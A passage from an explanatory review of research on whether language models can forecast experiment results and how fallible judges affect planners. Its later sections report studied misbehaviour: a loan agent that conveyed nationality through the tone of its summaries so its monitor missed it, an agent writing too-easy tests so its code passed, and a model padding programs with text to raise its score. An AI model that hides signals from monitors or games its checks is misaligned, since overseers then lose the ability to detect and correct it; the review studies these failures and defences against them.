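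Telling a model to disregard the result helps only partly. In Nakayashiki's experiment with lessons drawn from unlucky failures, one prompt told the model to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome. Later sessions then picked the worse tool 7.5% of the time, down from 11.6%. A different prompt, which used the same instructions after successes and failures and let the model answer that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1%.

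## Can models tell which research experiments will work?

A machine-learning experiment is often a plan to change a program to try to improve its score. Running the experiment shows how much the score changed, so researchers can test whether a model predicted both the direction and the size of the change. Good predictions would be useful because research agents can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them. The best current models do far better than chance, and they improve a lot when they can read the results of earlier experiments.

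### Predicting the change in score

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) used eight past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds from photos and predicting New York taxi fares. Each task started with a working program that scored near the middle of the leaderboard. A model proposed and made four changes to it, then proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for every task, which produced 288 ideas, 269 of them with usable results.

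Five models then predicted the new score for each idea. Each model received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code change. To put the tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each score change by σ, the standard deviation of all score changes on that task.

| Model | R² | Correct direction | Predicted change per 1σ of actual change | Actual change per 1σ of predicted change |
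|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57σ | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56σ | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25σ | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21σ | 0.62σ |

R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and results, so Opus 5.5's correlation was 0.70. For comparison, a judge's scores for household plans had an average correlation of 0.03 with success. The models also showed none of the general optimism that inflated their forecasts on coding tasks.

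Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, for example, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would underestimate the largest changes, because they are partly due to luck and to details that nobody could foresee.

But someone deciding which experiments to run needs to know how large the actual change is likely to be, given the prediction. The last column of the table gives an estimate of this, calculated by dividing R² by the figure in the fourth column. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change averaged about 0.8σ. By this measure, all five models somewhat overestimated the changes.

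The researchers also made the results easier to predict than they would be in ordinary research. For half of the ideas, they asked the model for a change that would make the score worse but a competent researcher might propose in good faith. This gave them failures as well as successes to study, but it also widened the spread of results, which tends to raise R². If ordinary proposals had three quarters as much variance and Opus 5.5's errors stayed the same size, its R² would be about 0.32 instead of 0.49.

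The requests also affect the figures for direction. About 67% of the ideas meant to improve the score did so, as did about 19% of those meant to worsen it. Someone who knew only which request produced each idea could therefore have predicted the direction correctly about 74% of the time. The forecasters didn't see the requests, but they may sometimes have recognised an idea that another model had chosen because it looked likely to fail.

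Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on the toxic comment classification task and 0.39 on the dog breed task, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

One of the easier ideas came from a task to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that records whether the giver's username was known, since a known username strongly suggests that somebody gave a pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, and the actual improvement was 2.75σ. Kimi K3 predicted that the score would get worse.

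For the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra was asked to make the score worse and proposed increasing regularisation tenfold. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1σ. Each idea was run only once, so nobody knows how much of such an error is noise, or how high an R² is possible.

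### Do models favour their own ideas?

A model that judges its own proposed experiments might overrate them. Bansal and colleagues tested this for the three models that had written ideas. For each idea, they calculated how far the proposing model's prediction was above its usual prediction for a change of that size, then compared this with the same figure for the other four models. This adjusts for the quality of the idea and for any general optimism.

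On average, models rated their own ideas 0.01σ higher than other models did, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ. Any favouritism was tiny compared with the models' ordinary errors. However, the models were asked for a measurable score and weren't told who came up with each idea. A model asked how promising or original an idea is might still favour its own.

### How much do past results help?

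The forecasters in that experiment knew the current score but not how other changes to the program had turned out. A research group usually has records of earlier changes and their results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, assembled 2,653 such records from nine research settings, including training small language models, teaching models to write code, and making a model run faster. The experiments took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

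In five of the settings, Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of experiments it hadn't seen, with and without records of earlier experiments in its prompt. Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the experiments with the actual order. They also gave the same records to two simple statistical methods. The nearest-neighbour method predicts the median result of the most similar past experiments, and ridge regression adds up a learned weight for each feature of the proposed change.

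| Setting | Past records | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Tuning a model for maths | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Tuning a model for code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
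| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Records raised Opus 5's average from 0.506 to 0.774. Ridge regression, a statistical method from 1970 with no built-in information about machine learning, averaged about 0.60 using the records, so it ranked experiments better than Opus 5 did without them. But when Opus 5 had the records too, it ranked experiments better than either statistical method in all five settings.

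Some of the gain could come from records that nearly duplicate the test experiments. Wang and colleagues describe removing near-duplicates only for a separate test, in which Opus 5 received 244 records from four settings and predicted results in a fifth. Across five language-model training settings, its average rank correlation rose from 0.628 without records to 0.729 with them, although the improvement was clearly distinguishable from zero in only three. Nearest neighbours averaged 0.36 and ridge regression 0.25, both far worse than Opus 5 without records.

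The statistical methods did badly because the same change can help one system and harm another. One example involves Muon, an optimiser (an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training). Most changes involving Muon had helped in the other four settings, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the score in the fifth setting, Nanochat, by 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the score 0.036 worse. Opus 5, which read a description of the system but no records, predicted that the score would be 0.035 worse.

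Records also mattered more than the choice of model. In the first setting in the table, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, whose rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Even the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. More reasoning seems to have helped more in the Kaggle experiment, where it raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 but made little difference to the two weakest models.

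### Does better prediction lead to better choices?

A method can rank experiments well overall and still miss the best few. Wang and colleagues therefore used each method to choose three experiments from groups of 16. They measured regret, the gap between the best result in the group and the best among the three chosen. Records from the same setting cut Opus 5's regret by an average of 58%, and records from other settings cut it by 52%. But when the goal was to make a model run faster, for example, nearest neighbours had lower regret than Opus 5 with the same records.

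Some of these differences are smaller than the noise in the experiments. For training a small language model, records reduced regret from 0.0028 to 0.0007, while choosing at random gave 0.0132. But repeating the original training run with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.0054. The experiment with the best measured result may often not have been the best one, so a judge that didn't choose it may have lost nothing.

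Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer research project with eight rounds. In each round, the model received 16 new proposals, chose three to run, and saw their results. Starting with 244 records from the same setting raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other settings raised it by 11.6%. The comparison counts only the 24 experiments chosen during the project, not the 244 that produced the records. Records are therefore useful to a laboratory that already has them, but these results don't show that it's worth running hundreds of experiments to get them.

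The predictions themselves are cheap. Scoring 16 proposals cost about $6.30, while a typical experiment cost about $127 in computing time.

### Choosing between two programs

A model can be asked which of two proposals will do better instead of being asked to predict a score. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), using 18,438 pairs made from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 Kaggle-style tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program would have been right 50.8% of the time.

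The judges also had a written report on the data. According to one report, only 8.5% of the examples belonged to the category of interest, so a program could look accurate by ignoring that category. On a smaller set of pairs, DeepSeek was right 56.7% of the time with the code alone and 61.3% with the report. With a report about the wrong data, it was right 56.8% of the time, so the improvement evidently came from the report's content and not just from a longer prompt.

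Running both programs doesn't always show which is better, because an agent normally tests them on data it has set aside, while the final score comes from different data. The program that did better in the agent's own test got the better final score only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek was right 61.5% of the time, about halfway between guessing and running the programs, and its predictions take seconds instead of hours.

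DeepSeek seems to have judged programs about equally well in lists of every length from two to five, with a rank correlation between 0.22 and 0.25 throughout. It chose the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Zheng and colleagues take the 31.1% as a sign that the model can't keep its judgements consistent over longer lists, but it seems more likely that choosing the best program simply gets harder when there are more to choose from.

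ForeAgent is an agent that predicts which changes will work before it runs any of them. It writes ten possible improvements, has a language model judge compare them in pairs, and runs only the one the judge prefers. A comparison counts only if the judge is at least 70% confident. On five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit, ForeAgent reached its best result about six times as fast as AIDE, the agent it was based on. It also outperformed about 6% more of the human contestants than AIDE did. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only five tasks and three runs of each.

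*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) reports a similar but modest gain. When a language model chose which candidate a research agent would run next, the agent's score on AIRS-Bench rose from 0.684 to 0.711.

### Learning from published research

Research papers contain thousands of comparisons between methods, so they are an attractive source of tests and training data. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) extracted pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model then chose the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without the training, it was right about 52% of the time.

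Twenty-five researchers and the system also judged the same 45 pairs about language models, with five researchers judging each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), a gap that could be chance. Still, the result suggests that experts find these comparisons very difficult when they have about nine minutes for each.

A small model can reach the same overall accuracy. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B on 10,619 pairs from public leaderboards. The trained model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored only 20.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers.

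The score was so low because of how the researchers counted correct answers. Models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Mule and colleagues therefore asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if the model chose the better idea both times. Here is how four imaginary judges would score:

| Judge | Average over both orders | Right in both orders |
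|---|---|---|
| Always knows the better idea | 100% | 100% |
| Picks a favourite at random and sticks to it | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin for each answer | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first idea | 50% | 0% |

One would expect a score of 20.1% from a model that can barely tell which idea is better and tends to favor one position, so the score doesn't mean that the model systematically preferred worse ideas.

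Wen and colleagues used the same rule, which complicates their claim that untrained models did no better than guessing. A judge that guessed each answer at random would score 25%, so GPT-4.1's 52% could reflect some real ability. It could also come from a judge whose preferences are consistent but unrelated to which experiments work. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also applies the rule, because swapping two candidates changed many models' answers, but it reports average accuracy over the two orders as well. Reporting both figures makes it easier to distinguish poor judgement from a preference for one position.

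### When the answer leaks

A test on published research can overstate a model's ability to judge ideas if the model has access to information about the results. The simplest case is a model that was trained on the paper. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues made sure every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search tool to earlier papers. They also told the model that summarised the ideas to leave out the results.

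A summary can still hint at which method won. Researchers usually publish a new method because it beat the alternatives, and they describe it in more detail than its rivals, so a judge could do well by recognising the paper's own method. To reduce this risk, Wen and colleagues took descriptions of the older methods from the papers that introduced them. They found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won.

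The researchers also had a language model suggest other superficial features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred from those it rejected, such as being more specialised. Across 289 of these features, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the better idea had the feature and 68.5% when the worse one did. Such features may therefore have influenced its choices, but they can't account for most of its accuracy.

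Unpublished experiments provide a cleaner test. Wen and colleagues used 35 ideas from an earlier study, half from a language model and half from researchers, which other researchers had since carried out. They paired each idea with an existing method, and the system predicted which would do better. Excluding ties, it was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 78%. The system may therefore be as accurate on unpublished work as on published work, or it may have very little ability to judge unpublished work. If most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the existing method would also score well.

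The small model's results give more reason for doubt. Mule and colleagues kept the ideas in the training and test sets separate, but both sets came from the same leaderboards. They then tested the model on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, using papers published in 2024 or later, and its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%. GPT-5's fell from 61.1% to 46.0%, so the new pairs were harder, but the trained model also no longer did better than GPT-5. Much of what it learned may have been specific to the leaderboards it trained on. It did better on test pairs from Wen and colleagues, at 63.4%, and a version trained to reason first reached 67.5%.

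New experiments don't remove the problem completely. Bansal and colleagues tested new ideas on old Kaggle competitions, many of which people have discussed online, so a forecaster may have read about which methods worked.

### Good ideas before and after the work

Human ratings don't solve the problem of judging research in advance either. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a research idea, spending 103 hours on average. A language-model agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Expert reviewers scored the ideas out of ten beforehand, and another group scored the finished projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had thought of them.

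| Score | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers preferred the AI ideas to the human ones beforehand, but the AI ideas' scores fell much further once researchers had carried out both. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, although with only 43 projects that difference could be chance.

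Early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas of the same kind would do best. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement scores on AI ideas, it was −0.32, but with 24 ideas even that isn't clearly different from zero. Reviewers disagree with each other, and the person doing the work affects the result, so even a good judge of ideas might not have achieved a high correlation.

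Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed and asked whether success would be interesting. Afterwards, they could see whether it had beaten existing methods and whether the comparison was fair. Some proposals also contained practical errors. One AI-generated idea required a dataset that didn't exist, and six required people to evaluate the results. The researchers replaced those human evaluations with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main finding.

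### Choosing experiments while results come in

Research rarely depends on a single prediction, because each result can guide the next experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models direct this process on eight unpublished research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. On each task, the model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments. The model could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

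The researchers also had 24 human experts do the same job with the same coding agent, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. They mainly measured how much computing time each needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

TasteVal tests a different skill from judging a plan in advance, because the model sees the result of every experiment. It can abandon a bad idea and build on a good one, so it can make many poor predictions and still do well if it learns from them quickly.

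Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately, on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The models saw each proposal and the earlier experiments from the same run, with their scores. The researchers measured errors relative to the typical change between one experiment and the next. Always predicting the best score so far gave an average error of 0.56, and always predicting the latest score gave 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation in training and scoring. The best models' errors were about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21.

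The average error in models' predictions of experiment scores has fallen steadily but slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Their efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The two measures use different scales, but the contrast suggests that models have become better researchers mainly for reasons other than more accurate score predictions.

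Feedback seems to account for part of the models' success. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from the models and didn't tell them how success would be measured. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts, who still had the scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. In almost every run, the models responded by building their own tests.

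Experts were still better at deciding whether a result was meaningful. In the runs the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

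## What happens when a fallible judge selects or trains the planner?

A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts decide which plan is executed or what a planner learns to write. Considering more plans raises the chance of finding one that works, but also the chance of finding a flawed one that the judge accepts.

### Why more attempts don't make an approval more reliable

Suppose 40% of a planner's plans are valid, and a judge accepts 85% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. Out of 100 plans, it accepts 34 of the 40 valid ones and 12 of the 60 invalid ones. So 34 of the 46 accepted plans are valid, or about 74%.

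If the planner keeps writing plans until the judge accepts one, and each plan has a 40% chance of being valid regardless of the earlier ones, the accepted plan is still valid 74% of the time. A plan accepted after nine rejections is as likely to be valid as one accepted on the first attempt, because both passed the same test. More attempts only increase the chance that the judge accepts a plan.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that this process returns a valid plan within N attempts:

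(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the chance that a single plan is both valid and accepted (0.34), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all (0.46). The first factor stays at 0.74 while the second approaches 1 as N grows, so the ceiling is 74%. A sound validator accepts no invalid plans, so *a* equals *s* and the ceiling is 100%.

Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes approvals less reliable as attempts increase. The table below shows results for the same judge on two invented sets of problems. In the first, every plan has a 40% chance of being valid. In the second, the chance is 75% for half the problems and 5% for the other half, which also averages 40%.

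| Attempts allowed | Equal problems: valid plan returned | Equal problems: accepted plans that are valid | Mixed problems: valid plan returned | Mixed problems: accepted plans that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 74% | 34% | 74% |
| 5 | 71% | 74% | 53% | 61% |
| No limit | 74% | 74% | 56% | 56% |

With one attempt, most of the accepted plans in the mixed set are for easy problems. With more attempts, the judge eventually accepts plans for the hard problems too, and 82% of those plans are invalid. The planner solves more problems with more attempts, but each approval is weaker evidence that a plan is valid.

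Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in solutions to maths problems. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found errors in 28% of the solutions to problems that had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models also rechecked the solutions and reported errors in only 24% and 13% of the last group, so using either model to audit the verifier would have understated the error rate there by about half or more.

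The best limit on the number of attempts depends on how much harm a bad plan does. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with short programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using a small set of tests as the judge and a much larger set to determine whether programs were correct. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong one that passed the small set received a fixed penalty, and returning nothing scored 0. Even with free computation, the best limit was often below ten attempts, and for a weak model with a high penalty it could be zero. In the mixed set above, the best limit is two if an invalid plan does as much harm as a valid one does good.

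Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were wrong more often when weaker models wrote them. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

### How much of the possible gain does ranking capture?

A judge can score a batch of plans instead of accepting or rejecting each one, and the user can then run the plan with the top score. In a simple model of how much this helps, the plans' true values and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with correlation *r* between them. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages.

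1. Plans with a given score have an average true value of *r* times that score. The rest of each plan's value has nothing to do with the score, so it averages out to zero.
2. Among *n* plans, the top score is on average some number *m* above the mean. For ten plans, *m* is about 1.54.
3. The plan with the top score therefore has an average true value of *r* × *m*.
4. True values follow the same bell curve as scores, so the plan that is really best has an average value of *m*.
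5. Dividing *r* × *m* by *m* leaves *r*.

So choosing the judge's top-ranked plan gives a share *r* of the best possible gain over a randomly chosen plan, however many plans there are. Bansal and colleagues apply this rule to their forecasts of machine-learning experiments, where Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49. Its correlation *r* is the square root of that, 0.70, so the idea it ranks first should give about 70% of the best idea's gain. For Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, the share is 36%.

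Under this model, even a weak judge is worth using if plans take few resources to write and many to run. But Kimi K3 would need to judge over 400 ideas to find one as good as Opus 5.5 would find among ten.

For household plans, the highest correlation between score and success was 0.18. Under the rule, that would give 18% of the possible gain, but this figure isn't reliable because a household task either succeeds or fails, so its results don't follow a bell curve. If 80% of plans succeed, a perfect judge choosing among four would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, because at least one of the four almost always works. A judge with a correlation of 0.18 would raise it by roughly 7 points, which is over a third of the possible gain.

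The more serious reason is that the 0.18 comes from comparing plans for different tasks, so it doesn't show how much it would help to use the judge to choose among several plans for the same task.

The bell-curve model also assumes that the judge is as informative about the plans it scores highest as about average ones. Iyengar shows that, as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the selected plan is correct approaches the judge's accuracy at the top of its score range. If a rare kind of bad plan gets extremely high scores, a large enough batch will contain one, and the judge will select it.

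### How revision collects false positives

In a self-critique loop, the planner revises its plan until the judge approves it. A planner whose valid plan is wrongly rejected may write another valid one in the next round, but if the judge wrongly approves an invalid plan, the run ends with the mistake uncorrected. False positives therefore build up from round to round. In the experiments by Bohnet and colleagues, much of the improvement came in the first round of revision, so later rounds added fewer valid plans while the wrongly approved ones remained.

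Revision carries a further risk that independent attempts don't, because the planner's changes can raise the judge's score without fixing the plan. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. CodeLlama-13B wrote Python programs to solve school maths problems, scored them itself, and revised them for up to ten rounds. It often copied a program and added an explanation in English instead of repairing the code. The explanation shared words with the maths problem, which raised the score, but the result no longer ran as a program. Accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. When the researchers gave a score of zero to anything that didn't run, accuracy rose to 42.2%.

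The loop also discarded correct queries. On one set of database queries, Chen and colleagues found 37 cases where revision failed to give the right answer but choosing the top-scored query from a batch succeeded. In 15 of them, the loop had found a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that the judge scored higher.

### How accurate must a judge be to guide a search?

Tree search uses the judge while the plan is unfinished. The planner proposes several next steps, the judge scores them, and the search extends the branches that score well and neglects the rest. This can save a lot of work, but one bad early score can cut off every route to the goal.

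Chen and colleagues compared tree search with re-ranking, which means writing a few complete plans and choosing the one with the top score. The plans were database queries and short maths programs. The researchers controlled the judge's accuracy by randomly reversing the correct score in a set share of cases. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge's accuracy was 80% or less. It did better at 90%, but took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

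Most real judges at the time fell short of the 90% threshold. Given one correct and one incorrect database query, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the correct one about 76% of the time, though its accuracy on the maths programs was 94%. These models are long out of date, and the threshold is specific to those tasks and that search method. Newer studies have found similar problems with judges trained to score individual steps.

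Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared judge-guided search with repeated independent attempts. On school maths problems, search was over 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. They then traced failed searches guided by one type of judge. In 77% to 89% of these, depending on the model and problems, the judge had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

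The comparison somewhat favoured repeated attempts, because it counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was right. In practice, someone would still have to pick out the right one. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), each method had to return a single answer. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions scored 72.7% on average over 23 sets of maths problems. The most accurate tree search scored 71.9%, not significantly different, and used more computation. The judge's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, and tree search depends on those early scores.

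Part of the trouble comes from always following the highest score. Suppose one branch can still reach the goal and scores one point higher on average than a dead end, but every score contains random noise with a standard deviation of one point. A single dead end will score higher than the good branch 24% of the time. With 20 dead ends, at least one will score higher about 78% of the time, because noise has more chances to raise a dead end's score.

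Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this effect and propose keeping a varied set of high-scoring branches instead of only the top ones. This improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average without changing the judge, and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar fix. Accuracy fell once the search grew beyond a moderate size, but a different rule for choosing branches made it rise with search size again.

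So the accuracy a judge needs depends partly on how heavily the search relies on each score. However, all of these later results come from maths problems, and a planning agent might not be able to return to a branch once it has acted.

### Training on approval given in advance

Developers can also use a judge's scores as rewards to train the planner through reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to do this, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), that relies on judgement before the results are known.

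Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it:

credit = reward now + expected later rewards

This lets an agent learn long strategies, including bad ones. An early step that makes a later score easier to cheat earns credit for the cheating. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

credit = reward now + overseer's approval

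The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed rule. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote invented loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each loan based only on the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. An agent that could pass nationality through the rewritten text undetected would therefore score higher.

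With ordinary training, the agent learned to do so through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent presented these figures as a strength when the applicant was Welsh, but warned that the margin was extremely low when the applicant was English. The monitor detected almost nothing, giving penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. But changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the agent's score, so its decisions depended on nationality.

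The MONA agent received the same rewards, but its rewriting step got no credit for the later loan decision. The agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In a second experiment, the agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its programs passed them but did badly on hidden tests. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

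An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. An overseer who couldn't foresee its value wouldn't have approved it. In a small grid game, agents could still learn the task from noisy approval. With a lot of noise, though, they needed credit for rewards several steps ahead, and giving more of that credit made cheating more likely.

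The approval also has to stay independent of results. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. MONA is meant for agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. The researchers don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

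### Do planners learn to please the judge?

MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, but an agent can still gain by making a single step look better to the overseer than it is. If a planner writes a whole plan at once and is scored on it, the whole plan counts as a single step, so training on those scores would reward a persuasive plan as much as a good one wherever the judge can't tell them apart.

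None of these experiments trained a planner on plan scores alone, so the evidence comes from related tasks. CodeLlama's English explanations raised its score within a few rounds, without any training. The loan agent learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality without its monitor noticing, but the penalty for mentioning nationality may not have taught it to hide anything. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed it only indirectly. The reward for correct loan decisions was evidently enough to produce the hidden signal.

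Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of solutions, one accepted and one rejected by a fallible verifier. Raising the number of attempts per problem from two to 16 increased the number of pairs from 5,246 to 16,241, but the model's average score on five maths tests fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. The researchers blame lucky guesses, which are solutions with right answers but broken reasoning. They also show that rare solutions require larger changes to the model, which can make training unstable, so the verifier's mistakes may not be the only cause.

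### Making the judge harder to fool

One safeguard is to add a second judge that the planner hasn't been selected or trained against. If the original judge's scores rise during training while the second judge's stay flat, the planner is probably learning to produce plans that the original judge scores highly, not better plans. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that a judge improved results most when it came from a different family than the model it was judging. Models gained least from checking their own answers. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

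Different judges can still make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges. Suppose two more judges with the same error rates join the one from the start of this section, and a plan is accepted if at least two of the three approve. If all their errors are independent, the share of accepted plans that are valid rises from 74% to 86%. If the same fifth of the invalid plans fools all three, it rises only to 76%.

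Combining the judge with a different kind of check can help more. Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs of database queries that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, and in half of them it had preferred a query that couldn't run. Automatically rejecting such queries raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 49.4% to 78.8%. Also showing it the queries' results raised accuracy only slightly further, to 79.6%. Part of a plan can often be tested in a similar way, such as by checking whether a file exists or a step's preconditions hold, and a planner can't change the result of such a test with persuasive wording.

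The most direct remedy is to execute a random sample of plans, where failure would do little harm or a safe test environment exists. If 37 of 50 accepted plans work, the estimated success rate is 74%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With 200 plans, the margin is about 6 points. The sample should also include some rejected plans, to estimate how many good ones the judge turns away.

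Iyengar's method uses a small sample of tasks with known answers to estimate the judge's errors, then decides how many attempts and judge calls to make. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible ones, while every fixed rule he tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. The estimates go out of date when the planner changes, so a planner in training needs a new sample periodically. If developers feed the results from these samples back into the planner's reward, they restore the incentive that MONA was designed to remove.
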